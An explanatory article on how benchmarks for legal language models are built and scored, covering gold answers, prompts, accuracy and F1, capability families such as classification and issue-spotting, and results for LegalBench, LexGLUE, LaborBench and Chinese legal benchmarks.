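# How benchmarks for legal language models test classification, extraction, reasoning, retrieval and question answering

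## What a legal benchmark is made of

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions or exercises, with answers settled in advance, that researchers use to measure how well a language model does legal work. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to text with text of its own. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Lawyers already use these programs to review contracts and compare the laws of different states, but the programs can make serious mistakes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) counts more than four hundred court cases worldwide that involved citations or statutes an AI tool had invented.

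A benchmark usually consists of several tasks, such as spotting a certain kind of contract clause. Each task is a list of test questions, and a formula turns the model's answers into a score.

### Items and gold answers

An item is one test question, made up of an input and a gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, the project page for LegalBench's 162 tasks, gives the example of hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered in court to prove what it asserts. The input describes a piece of evidence, and the gold answer is "yes" or "no". *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) prints another item in full. It describes a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model has to name the law that governs the contract. The gold answer is the Uniform Commercial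 Code, the US code for sales of goods, because a bike is a movable thing. A contract for services or land would fall under the common law, which judges have built up case by case.

How far to trust a benchmark's gold answers depends partly on where they come from. Legal professionals wrote many of LegalBench's items by hand. Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) took most of the gold answers in *LexGLUE*, an earlier benchmark, from official records, such as court findings on which human rights articles a state had violated. They expected these labels to be reliable but had no lawyers re-label a sample to check. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built LaborBench from tables in which lawyers at the US Department of Labor compare state unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen lawyers spend some six months on each update of the tables.

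Even those tables have omissions. Afane and colleagues ran a statutory search tool called STARA on LaborBench and scored it at 83% accuracy. They then read the statutes behind its apparent mistakes. On self-employment assistance, for instance, the official table listed ten states, and STARA had found five more that belonged there. Correcting such omissions raised its accuracy to 92%. The team, some of whom had helped build STARA, made these corrections only for STARA's answers, so the 92% is not comparable with the uncorrected scores of the other tools they tested. Still, the result suggests that errors in an answer key can lower a score by nine points.

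Using a gold answer also assumes that the law provides one. Guha and colleagues limited LegalBench to questions with objectively correct answers, while acknowledging that legal work often involves questions on which reasonable lawyers differ. Longer written answers are also harder to grade because no single wording is correct, so graders usually need a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts.

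### Statutes, opinions, clauses and the place they apply

Most items contain an extract from a statute, a judicial opinion or a contract. The Fifth Circuit Library's *Court Terms Glossary* defines a statute as a law passed by a legislature, and an opinion as a judge's written explanation of a court's decision. In the United States, opinions are also a source of law because courts follow precedent, a doctrine that Touro's *Primary Sources of Law* calls stare decisis.

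Only part of an opinion has this force. The holding is the court's ruling on a question of law that the case raised, according to FindLaw's *Holding*, an entry from a Merriam-Webster law dictionary. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) contrasts it with obiter dicta, a judge's other remarks, which can persuade a later court but do not bind it. If a model mistakes one of these remarks for the holding, it gives a lawyer an authority that a later court is free to ignore. CaseHOLD, a dataset in LexGLUE, tests a closely related skill. Each item is a passage from a court decision that cites an earlier case, with the statement of that case's holding removed, and the model must pick the missing statement from five candidates.

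A contract clause is a provision in a private agreement that creates rights and duties for the parties. One LegalBench task concerns audit rights, which let one party inspect the other's books, records or premises. In a sample item, the clause gives a party access at all times to an information system and all its data. The gold answer is "yes", although the clause does not contain the word "audit" and a keyword search for that word would miss it.

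Statutes and precedents hold only within a jurisdiction, the territory or court system whose law applies. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022), who introduced the LegalBench prototype, point out that the relevant rule in California might differ from the one in New York. A benchmark item that doesn't state the jurisdiction may therefore have no correct answer.

For LaborBench, Hariri and Ho wrote each question once, with a blank for the jurisdiction, and filled the blank from the rows of the Labor Department's tables. Most of the tables cover the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. One template is about whether a claimant can choose to have state income tax withheld from unemployment benefits, and its gold answer depends on the jurisdiction.

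In one example from Afane and colleagues, the question is whether a state has statutory authority to recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. The answer is yes in Alabama and no in Alaska. The survey tool of Westlaw, a commercial legal research service, answered "yes" for both states and pointed to unrelated sections of Alaska's code. Lexis+ AI, from Westlaw's competitor LexisNexis, listed neither state as having this authority. Each tool was right about one state, as any tool that gave the same answer for every state would be, while STARA was right about both.

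A legal benchmark's answers also depend on the date of the law behind them. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes yes/no questions about housing law in particular states, answered by legally trained researchers and students who had searched the relevant state's law. The accompanying statutes are mostly the 2021 versions. LaborBench is based on the 2023 edition of the Labor Department's tables. Legislatures amend these laws, so a model with newer information could give an answer that is correct today and be marked wrong.

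### Prompts and test splits

The prompt is the text the model receives. It usually contains an instruction, the item's input and a cue for the answer, and sometimes a statement of the legal rule. A "zero-shot" prompt has no worked examples. A "few-shot" prompt includes a handful, so that the model can pick up the pattern and the expected form of the answer.

*ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (Chalkidis, 2023) includes a zero-shot prompt for a task about unfair terms in consumer contracts. The prompt gives a sentence from a website's terms of service, then lists eight kinds of unfair term, such as "unilateral change" and "arbitration", with "none" as a ninth option. In the example, the company tells European customers that it cannot offer them the European Commission's dispute platform, and the gold answer is "none".

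Worked examples can raise or lower a model's score. When Chalkidis added eight of them to this task, the score of the ChatGPT model he tested rose from 41.4 to 64.7 out of 100. On a task with 100 possible labels for contract provisions, eight examples lowered the score from 70.1 to 62.1. He guesses that eight examples can show only a few of the 100 labels and so bias the model towards those few.

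The choice of examples in a prompt also affects the score. Guha and colleagues (2023) built five prompts for the same task, each with four solved items drawn at random. On the task of deciding whether a sentence from an opinion overrules an earlier case, one small open model scored more than 20 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst. They also rewrote technical instructions in plain language for five tasks. This clearly raised the score of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, on four of them, by up to 21 points, and lowered it on the fifth. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with a prompt, and a comparison is hard to interpret if the prompts differ. When Afane and colleagues tested commercial tools, for example, Westlaw's accepted only 300 characters of input, so they had to give it a shorter version of the background that the other systems received.

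A benchmark also needs a way to read a model's replies. LegalBench's classification tasks require an exact match with an expected label. Guha and colleagues attribute the Vicuna models' low scores to frequent blank spaces and random characters where a label should have been, so those scores measure little of the models' legal ability.

Benchmark builders divide a task's items into splits. Developers may use the training split to train a model or as a source of worked examples. They hold back the test split for scoring, because a model that has already seen an item may repeat the answer from memory. LexGLUE also has a development split for choosing settings, and it divides most of its datasets by date. In its human rights data, the training cases run from 2001 to 2016 and the test cases from 2017 to 2019. This resembles real use, where a model has to handle cases newer than those it was trained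 on.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a model has to find the 5 clauses in a 20-clause contract that are relevant to a lawyer's question. It returns 6 clauses, 4 of which are relevant. It has missed 1 relevant clause, returned 2 irrelevant ones, and correctly left out the other 13.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here (4 + 13) / 20, or 85%. Precision is the share of returned results that are right, 4 / 6 or 67%. Recall is the share of right results that the model returned, 4 / 5 or 80%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) through their harmonic mean:

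F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 with high recall alone. A single metric is rarely enough to evaluate a model.

| What the model returns | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 clauses, 4 of them relevant | 85% | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
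| Nothing | 75% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| All 20 clauses | 25% | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |

A model that returns no clauses is 75% accurate when 75% of the clauses are irrelevant. Benchmarks with uneven class sizes therefore often report F1 or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each class.

F1 gives no credit for correct rejections, so it can rank tools differently from accuracy. In the LaborBench results of Afane and colleagues, answering "yes" to every question yields an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. Westlaw's tool had a higher accuracy, 0.58, but a lower F1, 0.64. Lexis+ AI had the highest accuracy of the three, 0.64, but an F1 of only 0.41 because it found only 29% of the provisions that exist. Accuracy and F1 therefore rank the three in opposite orders. Which ranking is more useful depends on the work. A lawyer who checks every hit can tolerate low precision, but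 those checks won't reveal provisions the tool missed.

When a task has many labels, researchers need to combine results across labels. Micro-F1 pools all decisions before computing the score, so common labels dominate. Macro-F1 computes a score for each label and averages the scores, which gives rare labels equal weight.

### From trained models to prompted ones

LexGLUE was released in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022, when language models still had to be adapted to each task separately. Chalkidis and colleagues collected seven English datasets, with sources including European human rights cases, US Supreme Court opinions, EU laws and contracts. The models had 110 to 149 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by later standards. For each classification task, the team added an output layer with one unit per label, then trained the whole model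 on that task's examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Each resulting model could do only its own task, such as sorting contract provisions into 100 categories.

Fine-tuning needs a lot of labelled data. LexGLUE excluded datasets with fewer than about 5,000 documents, and its training splits range from 5,000 to 60,000 items. Because lawyers' time is expensive, this need for data limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that CUAD, a dataset of about 500 expert-labelled contracts, cost $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract. Benchmark builders without that kind of money had to use labels that already existed, such as those in a court's database.

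Prompted models need no training set, but at first they did worse than fine-tuned ones. In March 2023 Chalkidis rewrote LexGLUE's items as prompts and tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the first ChatGPT model available to developers, on up to 1,000 items from each dataset. The run cost $26.24. The model's average micro-F1 was 49.0, against 78.9 for the best fine-tuned models, and he advised practitioners to keep using those. Both the model and the advice are now out of date.

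If a model needs only an instruction and a few solved items, lawyers can spend their time creating new tasks instead of labelling thousands of training examples. The LegalBench prototype of September 2022 took this approach, and most of its 44 tasks had 5 training items and about 95 test items. Guha and colleagues estimated that any legal professional could design and build a task of this size in a matter of hours, and they invited lawyers to contribute tasks. The 2023 release had 162 tasks, sorted by type of legal reasoning, with training splits of 2 to 8 items.

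According to the release's own list, 86 of the 162 tasks come from three existing contract datasets, which the team cut up into short questions. CUAD alone supplied 38 of them. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, finds that builders of general legal benchmarks tend to recast older datasets for prompted models, often as question answering. These benchmarks therefore still rely heavily on the expensive labelling of the earlier period.

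Small tasks also give noisier scores, which is one reason Chalkidis and colleagues left out small datasets. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on a 95-item test will typically fall between 72% and 88%, while its score on LexGLUE's largest test split, which has 10,000 items, will typically fall within a point of 80%. A five-point gap between two models on a single hearsay-sized task could easily be luck.

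## How legal tasks are sorted into capability families

LegalBench gives each model 162 scores, one per task, which is too many for most readers to take in. Benchmark builders therefore group tasks said to test the same ability into capability families and compare models by family. Hazy Research, the Stanford lab that hosts LegalBench's website, writes there that the grouping allows broader observations about what different models can do, in terms lawyers already know.

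Researchers group tasks in at least three ways: by the operation a model performs on a text, by the kind of legal reasoning involved, or by level, from recalling the law to applying it. A task that counts as reasoning in one scheme may count as interpretation in another, so the claim that a model is good at legal reasoning means little unless the reader knows which tasks were used to test it.

### Sorting by operation

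Hou and colleagues took the tasks of ten legal benchmarks, merged similar ones and sorted the result into seven capabilities.

| Capability | What the model does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Computes times, amounts of money and other quantities under legal rules | The length of a time limit, the amount involved in a crime |
| Classification | Assigns one or more labels to a legal text | The type of a clause, the charge that fits the facts of a case |
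| Information extraction | Pulls the required content out of a legal text | Names, events, arguments, summaries |
| Knowledge assessment | Recalls and recites basic legal knowledge | Legal concepts, proofreading, translation |
| Question answering | Finds the relevant information and gives a reasonable, fluent answer | Legal advice, questions about basic legal knowledge |
| Reasoning | Draws inferences from several texts | Whether a contract supports a claim about it, multi-hop problems |
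| Retrieval | Finds similar cases or relevant articles of law for a given case | Case search, article recommendation |

All ten benchmarks test classification, while arithmetic and knowledge assessment are underrepresented.

Sorting tasks by operation is practical because the operation largely determines how to score them. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two groups. In decision tasks, which include classification, extraction and the ranking of search results, a model chooses, ranks or predicts something, and evaluators can use measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. In generation tasks, the model writes a text, and evaluators compare it with a reference answer or have a person or another model grade it.

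Some of the seven capabilities contain tasks that don't obviously belong together. Hou and colleagues put summarisation under information extraction, even when the model writes the summary in its own words instead of copying sentences from the judgment. They put proofreading and translation under knowledge assessment, although in both the model changes a text it has been given. Working out which articles of law apply to a case appears under both classification (as part of predicting a court's judgment) and retrieval (as part of recommending articles).

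Companies also mix criteria when they sort legal tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model developed at Thomson Reuters, the publisher behind Westlaw. Its legal results have separate rows for four operations (retrieval, reasoning, classification and summarisation), but also for contract understanding, which is defined by a type of document, and for two named benchmarks, one of them LegalBench. A task that involves classifying contract clauses could go under classification, contract understanding or LegalBench.

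### Sorting by legal reasoning

Guha and colleagues based LegalBench's categories mainly on IRAC (issue, rule, application and conclusion), the four steps US lawyers are taught to follow when analysing a problem. They illustrate these steps with an invented company, BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. A woman called Amy sues BusinessMart in federal court under diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, so the court must decide which state the company is a citizen of.

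The issue is where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The rule comes from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, in which the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and control its activities. To apply the rule, a lawyer notes that the chief executive and the board, who count as senior officers, work in California. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California. The sales in Texas and the factory in Florida don't matter under this rule, though someone who didn't know it might well have picked Texas.

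LegalBench has a category for each of the four steps, and two more for skills that don't fit neatly into IRAC:

- Issue-spotting (17 tasks): deciding whether a set of facts raises a certain legal question or concerns a certain area of law.
- Rule-recall (5 tasks): stating a legal rule from memory, or saying what the law of some jurisdiction allows. One item asks for the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court.
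- Rule-conclusion (12 tasks): giving the legal outcome of some facts under a stated rule.
- Rule-application (the same 12 tasks): explaining how the rule leads to that outcome.
- Interpretation (118 tasks): reading a legal text to extract information, answer a question or assign a category.
- Rhetorical-understanding (10 tasks): recognising what a piece of legal argument does, such as whether a sentence in an opinion defines a term.

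Since rule-conclusion and rule-application share their tasks, the benchmark has five separate groups, which add up to 162 tasks. (Another passage in the paper gives slightly different counts, which do not add up to 162.) For rule-conclusion, only the outcome counts. For rule-application, graders read the model's explanation and check whether it is free of errors and whether it contains any analysis. In the item about Alice's bike, an explanation could restate the sale, the rule and the right answer without a mistake but still fail on analysis if it never said that a bike is a good.

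The tasks in a category can test a narrower skill than its name implies. Sixteen of the 17 issue-spotting tasks use posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit and ask whether the post concerns a given area of law. In one post, a person on social support wonders why the authorities want a year of bank records, and the model has to say whether the post is about public benefits. Because the question names the issue, the model only has to recognise it, whereas a lawyer with a new client has to think of it unprompted.

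Each LegalBench task also tests one step on its own. In an exam, a law student takes one set of facts through all four steps, and a mistake about the rule makes the later steps wrong too. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench does not test this whole process. A model could therefore do well in every category and still be poor at writing a complete legal analysis.

The LegalBench team gathered tasks through an open call rather than filling in the categories one by one. It published the call in August 2022, spread it through mailing lists and conferences, and checked the submissions for legal correctness. Contributors offered tasks that they considered interesting or useful in practice. The datasets include published ones, ones that legal scholars had coded for their own research but never released, and ones that contributors made for LegalBench. The tasks draw on 36 collections of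 text. This approach brought in a wide variety of tasks but was unlikely to produce categories of similar size.

### Sorting by level

Several benchmarks of Chinese law sort their tasks by cognitive level instead. Most borrow from Bloom's taxonomy, which arranges learning goals in six steps: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) sorted the 20 tasks in LawBench into the first three steps: memorisation, understanding and applying. Memorisation has two tasks, including reciting an article of law from its number. Understanding has ten, including proofreading, summarisation and finding named people and objects in a judgment. Applying has eight, including predicting a prison term and advising a member of the public. The team's intuition is that a model must acquire the lower skills before it can excel at the higher ones.

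Dai, Feng and colleagues (2023) objected in *LAiW* that computer scientists had defined the existing tasks without regard to how lawyers think. They based their three levels on the legal syllogism, in which the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. They describe the levels as increasing in difficulty. Basic information retrieval (5 tasks) covers finding the premises, legal foundation inference (6 tasks) covers drawing preliminary conclusions from them, and complex legal application (3 tasks) covers the full reasoning from premises to conclusion.

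Later schemes have more levels. *LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) sorts 23 tasks and 14,150 questions into memorisation, understanding, logic inference, discrimination, generation and ethics. Unlike Fei and colleagues, Li, Ai and colleagues say that their levels do not imply a linear learning process. *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides seven dimensions into 11 tasks and 20 abilities. It matches most of the dimensions to steps in Bloom's taxonomy, pairing "create" with advanced arguments. However, all 8,385 questions are multiple choice, so even those at the "create" step don't require the model to write an argument.

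The levels do not seem to measure difficulty, because scores do not fall steadily from one level to the next. LexGenius offers a fairly clean test of this because every question has the same format. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested, fell from 67% on legal understanding to 46% on legal application, but then rose to 61% on legal reasoning, which corresponds to the next level ("analyse"), and 71% on legal ethics, which corresponds to the one after that ("evaluate"). Six legal professionals scored between 85% and 90% on every dimension. DeepSeek-R1's scores may have risen partly because a language model wrote the questions on softer topics such as ethics, which could have made them easier.

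In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of test, where a model picks the better of two answers to a legal question. The test's five levels are knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 92% of the time on knowledge, 87% on analysis and 81% on understanding, its lowest score.

In LAiW, most of the specialised legal models scored nearly 20 points higher on complex application than on the two easier levels. Dai and colleagues concluded that these models had learned to produce legal prose without the logic behind it. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence. The team scored most of the easier tasks by F1 and the complex ones by how many words and phrases an answer shared with a reference text, and there is no reason to think that a score of 50 is equally good on both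 scales. One legal model, Lawyer-LLaMA, scored 86 on a complex task built from a reading-comprehension dataset, but 34 and 32 on the other two complex tasks. GPT-4's averages fell with each level, as expected, from 81 to 69 to 59. I would treat a level's name as a description of the work its builders had in mind, and judge difficulty from the scores.

### One clause, five tasks

The same piece of law can serve as material for very different tasks. Take this invented audit-rights clause:

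> Buyer may inspect Supplier's records once in each calendar year, on thirty days' written notice. If an inspection shows that Supplier has overcharged Buyer by more than 5%, Supplier shall pay the cost of the inspection.

| Family | What the model receives | What it must produce | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The clause, and the question whether it gives a party a right to audit the other | A label | Yes |
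| Extraction | The clause, and an instruction to find the notice period | A span | "thirty days" |
| Reasoning | The clause, and the facts that an inspection found a bill of $106,000 for goods that should have cost $100,000 | A conclusion about who pays for the inspection | Supplier |
| Retrieval | A question about inspecting a supplier's records, and 5,000 clauses from many contracts | A ranked list of clauses | This clause and any others that answer the question |
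| Question answering | The clause, and a message from Buyer's manager: "I think they're overbilling us. Can we check their books, and who pays?" | A written answer | A model answer or a rubric |

A model can get the classification item right by noticing the words "inspect" and "records", but for the reasoning item it has to work out that the overcharge is about 6%, compare that with the threshold and infer the consequence.

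Each task also creates a different problem for the person writing the gold answer. In extraction, they have to decide whether "thirty days' written notice" is also correct. In retrieval, they have to know about every other relevant clause among the 5,000, or the benchmark will penalise a model for finding one they missed. A good answer to the manager's question would mention the yearly limit, the notice and the 5% threshold, and point out that the clause doesn't specify who pays if the overcharge is smaller. A rubric that left out this last point would give a model no credit for noticing it.

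### Three questions for placing a task

Readers can use the table to place an unfamiliar task in a capability family by checking what the benchmark supplies, what the model must produce, and what knowledge the model must already have.

The easiest feature of a legal task to identify is usually its output. A label from a fixed list points to classification, a span to extraction, a list of documents to retrieval, and free text to question answering. The input then shows whether the task also involves reasoning. If a model gets a single clause and returns a label, the task can fairly be called classification. If it gets a rule and some facts, or a contract and a claim about the contract, it has to combine the two, so the task involves reasoning even if the answer is just "yes" or "no".

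What a model must already know depends on the prompt. LegalBench's prompt for the bike item starts by explaining which contracts fall under the Uniform Commercial Code and which under the common law, so the item tests whether a model can apply that rule. Without the explanation, the item would also test whether the model remembers the rule, and a wrong answer could come from either failing to remember it or failing to apply it.

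Charge prediction, a task in LawBench, shows why it is worth recording what a benchmark supplies, what the model must produce and what it must already know. The benchmark supplies the facts of a criminal case, and the model must use its own knowledge of criminal law to name one or more charges. Hou and colleagues put the task under classification, which fits its output, but a model has to apply the law to get it right, and Fei and colleagues categorize it that way. Fei and colleagues give each task two labels, one for its level and one for its type of output, and I think more benchmarks should do this.

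A task's capability family can change even when the underlying data stay the same. In the contract dataset CUAD, models originally had to find spans in long contracts, which is extraction. Guha and colleagues turned this into yes/no questions about single clauses, which is classification. Li and colleagues converted every LexEval task outside the generation level to multiple choice, including named entity recognition, so a model can pick the right name from a list without showing that it can find the name in a document.

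### Where the schemes disagree

Schemes differ on how to classify contract entailment, the task of deciding whether a contract supports a given claim. Hou and colleagues call it reasoning because the model has to relate two texts, while Guha and colleagues call it interpretation because the model has to work out what a contract says. Both descriptions are accurate, but LegalBench has 14 such tasks, so a comparison of models on "reasoning" could include all 14 or none, depending on the scheme. The two teams also disagree about a task in which a model has to say whether a court in a discrimination case relied on statistical evidence. Hou and colleagues classify it as reasoning, and Guha and colleagues classify it as rhetorical understanding.

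The level-based schemes differ just as much from each other.

| Task | Hou and colleagues | Fei and colleagues, LawBench | Dai and colleagues, LAiW | Li and colleagues, LexEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Information extraction | Understanding | Basic information retrieval | Generation |
| Proofreading | Knowledge assessment | Understanding | Not included | Discrimination |
| Finding the article of law that fits the facts | Classification or retrieval | Applying | Basic information retrieval | Logic inference |

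The last row is the most striking because all three benchmarks took this task from the same dataset of Chinese criminal cases. Fei and colleagues put it in the top level of LawBench, treating it as a test of whether a model can apply its knowledge to a case. Dai and colleagues put it in the bottom level of LAiW, treating it as collecting a premise for a later argument.

The newer *Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by what people without legal training need, into two families, instant question answering and legal text generation. It places the detection of unfair terms in terms of service under question answering, whereas LexGLUE treats the same task as classification and LegalBench treats it as interpretation. "Question answering" scores from two benchmarks may therefore cover different tasks, which readers can check by comparing the task lists.

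### What uneven families do to an average

LegalBench's families vary widely in size. Interpretation has 118 of the 162 tasks (73%), including all 86 from the three large contract datasets, while rule-recall has 5 (3%). Most tasks, 112 (69%), are binary classification, and only 7 require an open-ended written answer. Guha and colleagues attribute the large share of interpretation and contract tasks to how common such documents are and how much commercial interest they attract. Evidence law has a single task, on hearsay.

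Some benchmarks omit entire capability families. None of LegalBench's six categories is retrieval, and Fei and colleagues left case retrieval out of LawBench because the documents were too long for most models at the time. An average score on either benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether a model can find the right case.

The sizes matter as soon as someone reduces the benchmark to one number. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than an old one on each of the 5 rule-recall tasks and the same on everything else. The mean over all tasks rises by

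5 × 10 / 162 ≈ 0.3 points.

If one first averages within each of the five separate groups and then takes the mean of the five results, it rises by

10 / 5 = 2 points.

A 10-point gain on all the interpretation tasks would raise the mean over tasks by 7.3 points and the mean over categories by 2. The mean over tasks is therefore mostly a score for interpretation. In the mean over categories, each rule-recall task counts about 24 times as much as each interpretation task, so an unusual result on one rule-recall task can shift the mean. Both means are valid, but they measure different things, and it is safer to look at the five category scores separately.

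The choice can also change which model ranks higher. Dai and colleagues compute LAiW's total score as the mean of its three level averages, so each of the three complex tasks counts for a ninth of the total and each of the six inference tasks for an eighteenth. By this measure, Lawyer-LLaMA beats another legal model, ChatLaw, by 29.3 to 25.8. A plain mean of the same fourteen scores puts ChatLaw ahead, by 27.5 to 24.6, because ChatLaw did much better on the basic tasks but scored zero on two of the three complex ones.

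## Classification of clauses, cases and questions

Classification tasks are easy to score because each answer comes from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why benchmarks contain so many of them. Scores depend on legal ability, but also on how much text the model labels at once, which labels it can choose from, which examples the prompt contains and how a program parses the reply.

### Units, labels and examples

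LegalBench's items on unfair terms of service average 34 words, or about a sentence, while its items on companies' supply chain disclosures run to one or two pages. In 2023, Guha and colleagues tested the commercial models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, which averaged 74 to 75% balanced accuracy on the disclosures and at least 88% on short contract clauses. The questions also differ, so length probably explains only part of the gap.

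A whole court decision can be too large a unit to label. In the UK Employment Tribunal data from *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), each decision resolves 2.5 claims on average. A worker might win on unpaid wages and lose on discrimination, so neither "won" nor "lost" would describe the case. Watson and colleagues therefore label each claim separately.

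The label set can be binary, as in most of LegalBench, or offer one choice among many. It can also allow several labels at once, and then the benchmark needs a rule for answers that are partly right. *JPO* (2026), a method for training models to predict criminal judgments, multiplies precision by recall:

score = (correct charges / predicted charges) × (correct charges / gold charges)

Suppose a court convicted someone of theft and fraud, and the model predicts only theft. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and the score is 0.5. F1 would be 0.67, and a metric that requires the exact set of charges would be 0.

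LegalBench's prompts contain between zero and eight solved examples, depending on how many are available and how long they are. Some labels need more explanation than others. In *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo the facts of Chinese criminal cases and one fixed example. The model named the right charge in 50% of cases but the right article of the law in only 4%. The name of a charge, such as "fraud", describes the offence, but a model can't interpret an article number unless it has memorised the code.

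Examples seem to matter less for larger models. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts for labelling court opinions. The smallest Llama models did best with 15 solved examples, while the larger ones did better when asked to reason step by step. The largest model tested with examples, which has 70 billion parameters, gained nothing from them.

### When a program cannot read the answer

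LegalBench's exact-match scoring considers only the text before the first line break in a reply, and it works only if the model follows the format. Guha and colleagues had to list the permitted replies in some of their prompts for Claude-1 because they otherwise found it hard to extract a prediction from its text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a step-by-step prompt that asks the model to reason first and end with a set phrase followed by the letter of its answer, so that the program can locate the answer.

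A reply that the scoring program cannot read counts as wrong. In 2023 Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 3.9% on LegalBench's issue-spotting tasks. Nearly all of these are yes/no questions, on which always answering "no" would give 50% balanced accuracy, so a lack of legal knowledge cannot explain the score. If Vicuna's readable answers were no better than coin flips, only about 8% of its replies were readable. Guha and colleagues tried Vicuna's conversational prompt format, but it did not appear to help.

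Unreadable replies are a real problem for anyone who wants to use the model in software, but the remedy would be a better output format or a more tolerant program, and more legal training data might not help. A benchmark can separate formatting failures from legal errors by reporting the share of unreadable replies next to the score. *JPO* makes a similar separation in training, with one reward for following the required format and others for getting the statute, charge and sentence right.

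### Contract clauses and unfair terms

In each of LegalBench's 38 yes/no tasks from CUAD, the model must decide whether a clause is of a certain type, such as a non-compete clause or a cap on liability. An invented item for the anti-assignment task might read: "Supplier may not transfer this agreement without Buyer's written consent." The correct answer would be "yes", because the clause restricts a party from transferring the contract.

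LegalBench's task on unfair terms of service requires a single category for each sentence. The correct label for the invented sentence "We may change these terms at any time without notice" would be "unilateral change". A sentence that lets the company change its terms and also sends all disputes to arbitration could be hard to label, because it fits two categories.

Balanced accuracy is useful because most clauses in a contract are not of the type a lawyer is looking for. Suppose 5 of 100 clauses grant audit rights. One model always answers "no", while another finds 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 4 of the other 95.

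| Model | Accuracy | Right on the 5 audit clauses | Right on the other 95 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 95% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Finds 4, wrongly flags 4 | 95% | 80% | 96% | 88% |

The two models have the same accuracy, though the first is useless. Balanced accuracy distinguishes them, but it also has weaknesses. The second model scores 88% even though half of the clauses it flags are false alarms. And because there are only 5 audit clauses, finding or missing one changes balanced accuracy by 10 points.

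All three commercial models averaged at least 88% on the 38 CUAD tasks in 2023, so they could usually recognise a familiar type of clause when shown one. GPT-4 averaged only 47.8% on harder multiple-choice questions about merger agreements.

### Issue-spotting in forum posts

LegalBench's 16 tasks on forum posts, known as Learned Hands, each cover one area of law. For an invented post such as "My husband and I are separating, and I'm here on his visa. Can I stay?", the gold answer would be "yes" in the divorce and immigration tasks and "no" in the traffic task. Because each area is a separate question, a post can have several labels and each answer is still easy to score.

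GPT-4 averaged 82.9% on issue-spotting, far ahead of GPT-3.5 (60.9%) and Claude-1 (58.1%). Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, also beat GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, with 66.0%. Always giving the same answer scores 50%, so scores around 60% are only about 10 points better than that. Incite-Base, another open model, gave the same answer to every post on nine of the tasks.

Scores also varied widely between areas of law, which the average does not show. GPT-4 scored above 95% on immigration, traffic and estates, but 70.6% on torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. Torts are probably harder to identify because almost any account of someone being harmed might involve one, whereas a post about immigration will usually mention a visa or a border. All 16 tasks use posts from the same forum, so a model may do better or worse on the emails that a law firm receives.

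### Labelling court opinions

Legal scholars who study courts need to know what thousands of cases were about and how each one ended. They usually pay research assistants to read the opinions, and an assistant can label perhaps a few dozen an hour. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues built the CaselawQA benchmark from two databases that scholars had already labelled this way, one on the US Supreme Court and one on the federal courts of appeals. It has 260 tasks, 28% of which offer more than ten labels.

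In one task, the model reads a Supreme Court opinion and must determine whether the decision overruled one of the Court's own precedents. Under the prompt's instructions, phrases such as "no longer good law" count as overruling, but distinguishing a precedent (explaining why it does not apply to the present case) does not. In other tasks, the model must identify which court the case came from, or whether the outcome was liberal or conservative.

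Many of these labels are very unevenly distributed. The team removed items with the most common label until that label made up at most half of each task, instead of using balanced accuracy as the main measure. After this change, a model that always gives the most common answer scores 40% over the whole benchmark.

The team also fine-tuned small open models on all 260 tasks and called them Lawma. Training used different cases from the test.

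| Model | How it was adapted | Accuracy on CaselawQA |
|---|---|---|
| Lawma 8B | Fine-tuned | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 77% |
| Lawma 135M | Fine-tuned | 77% |
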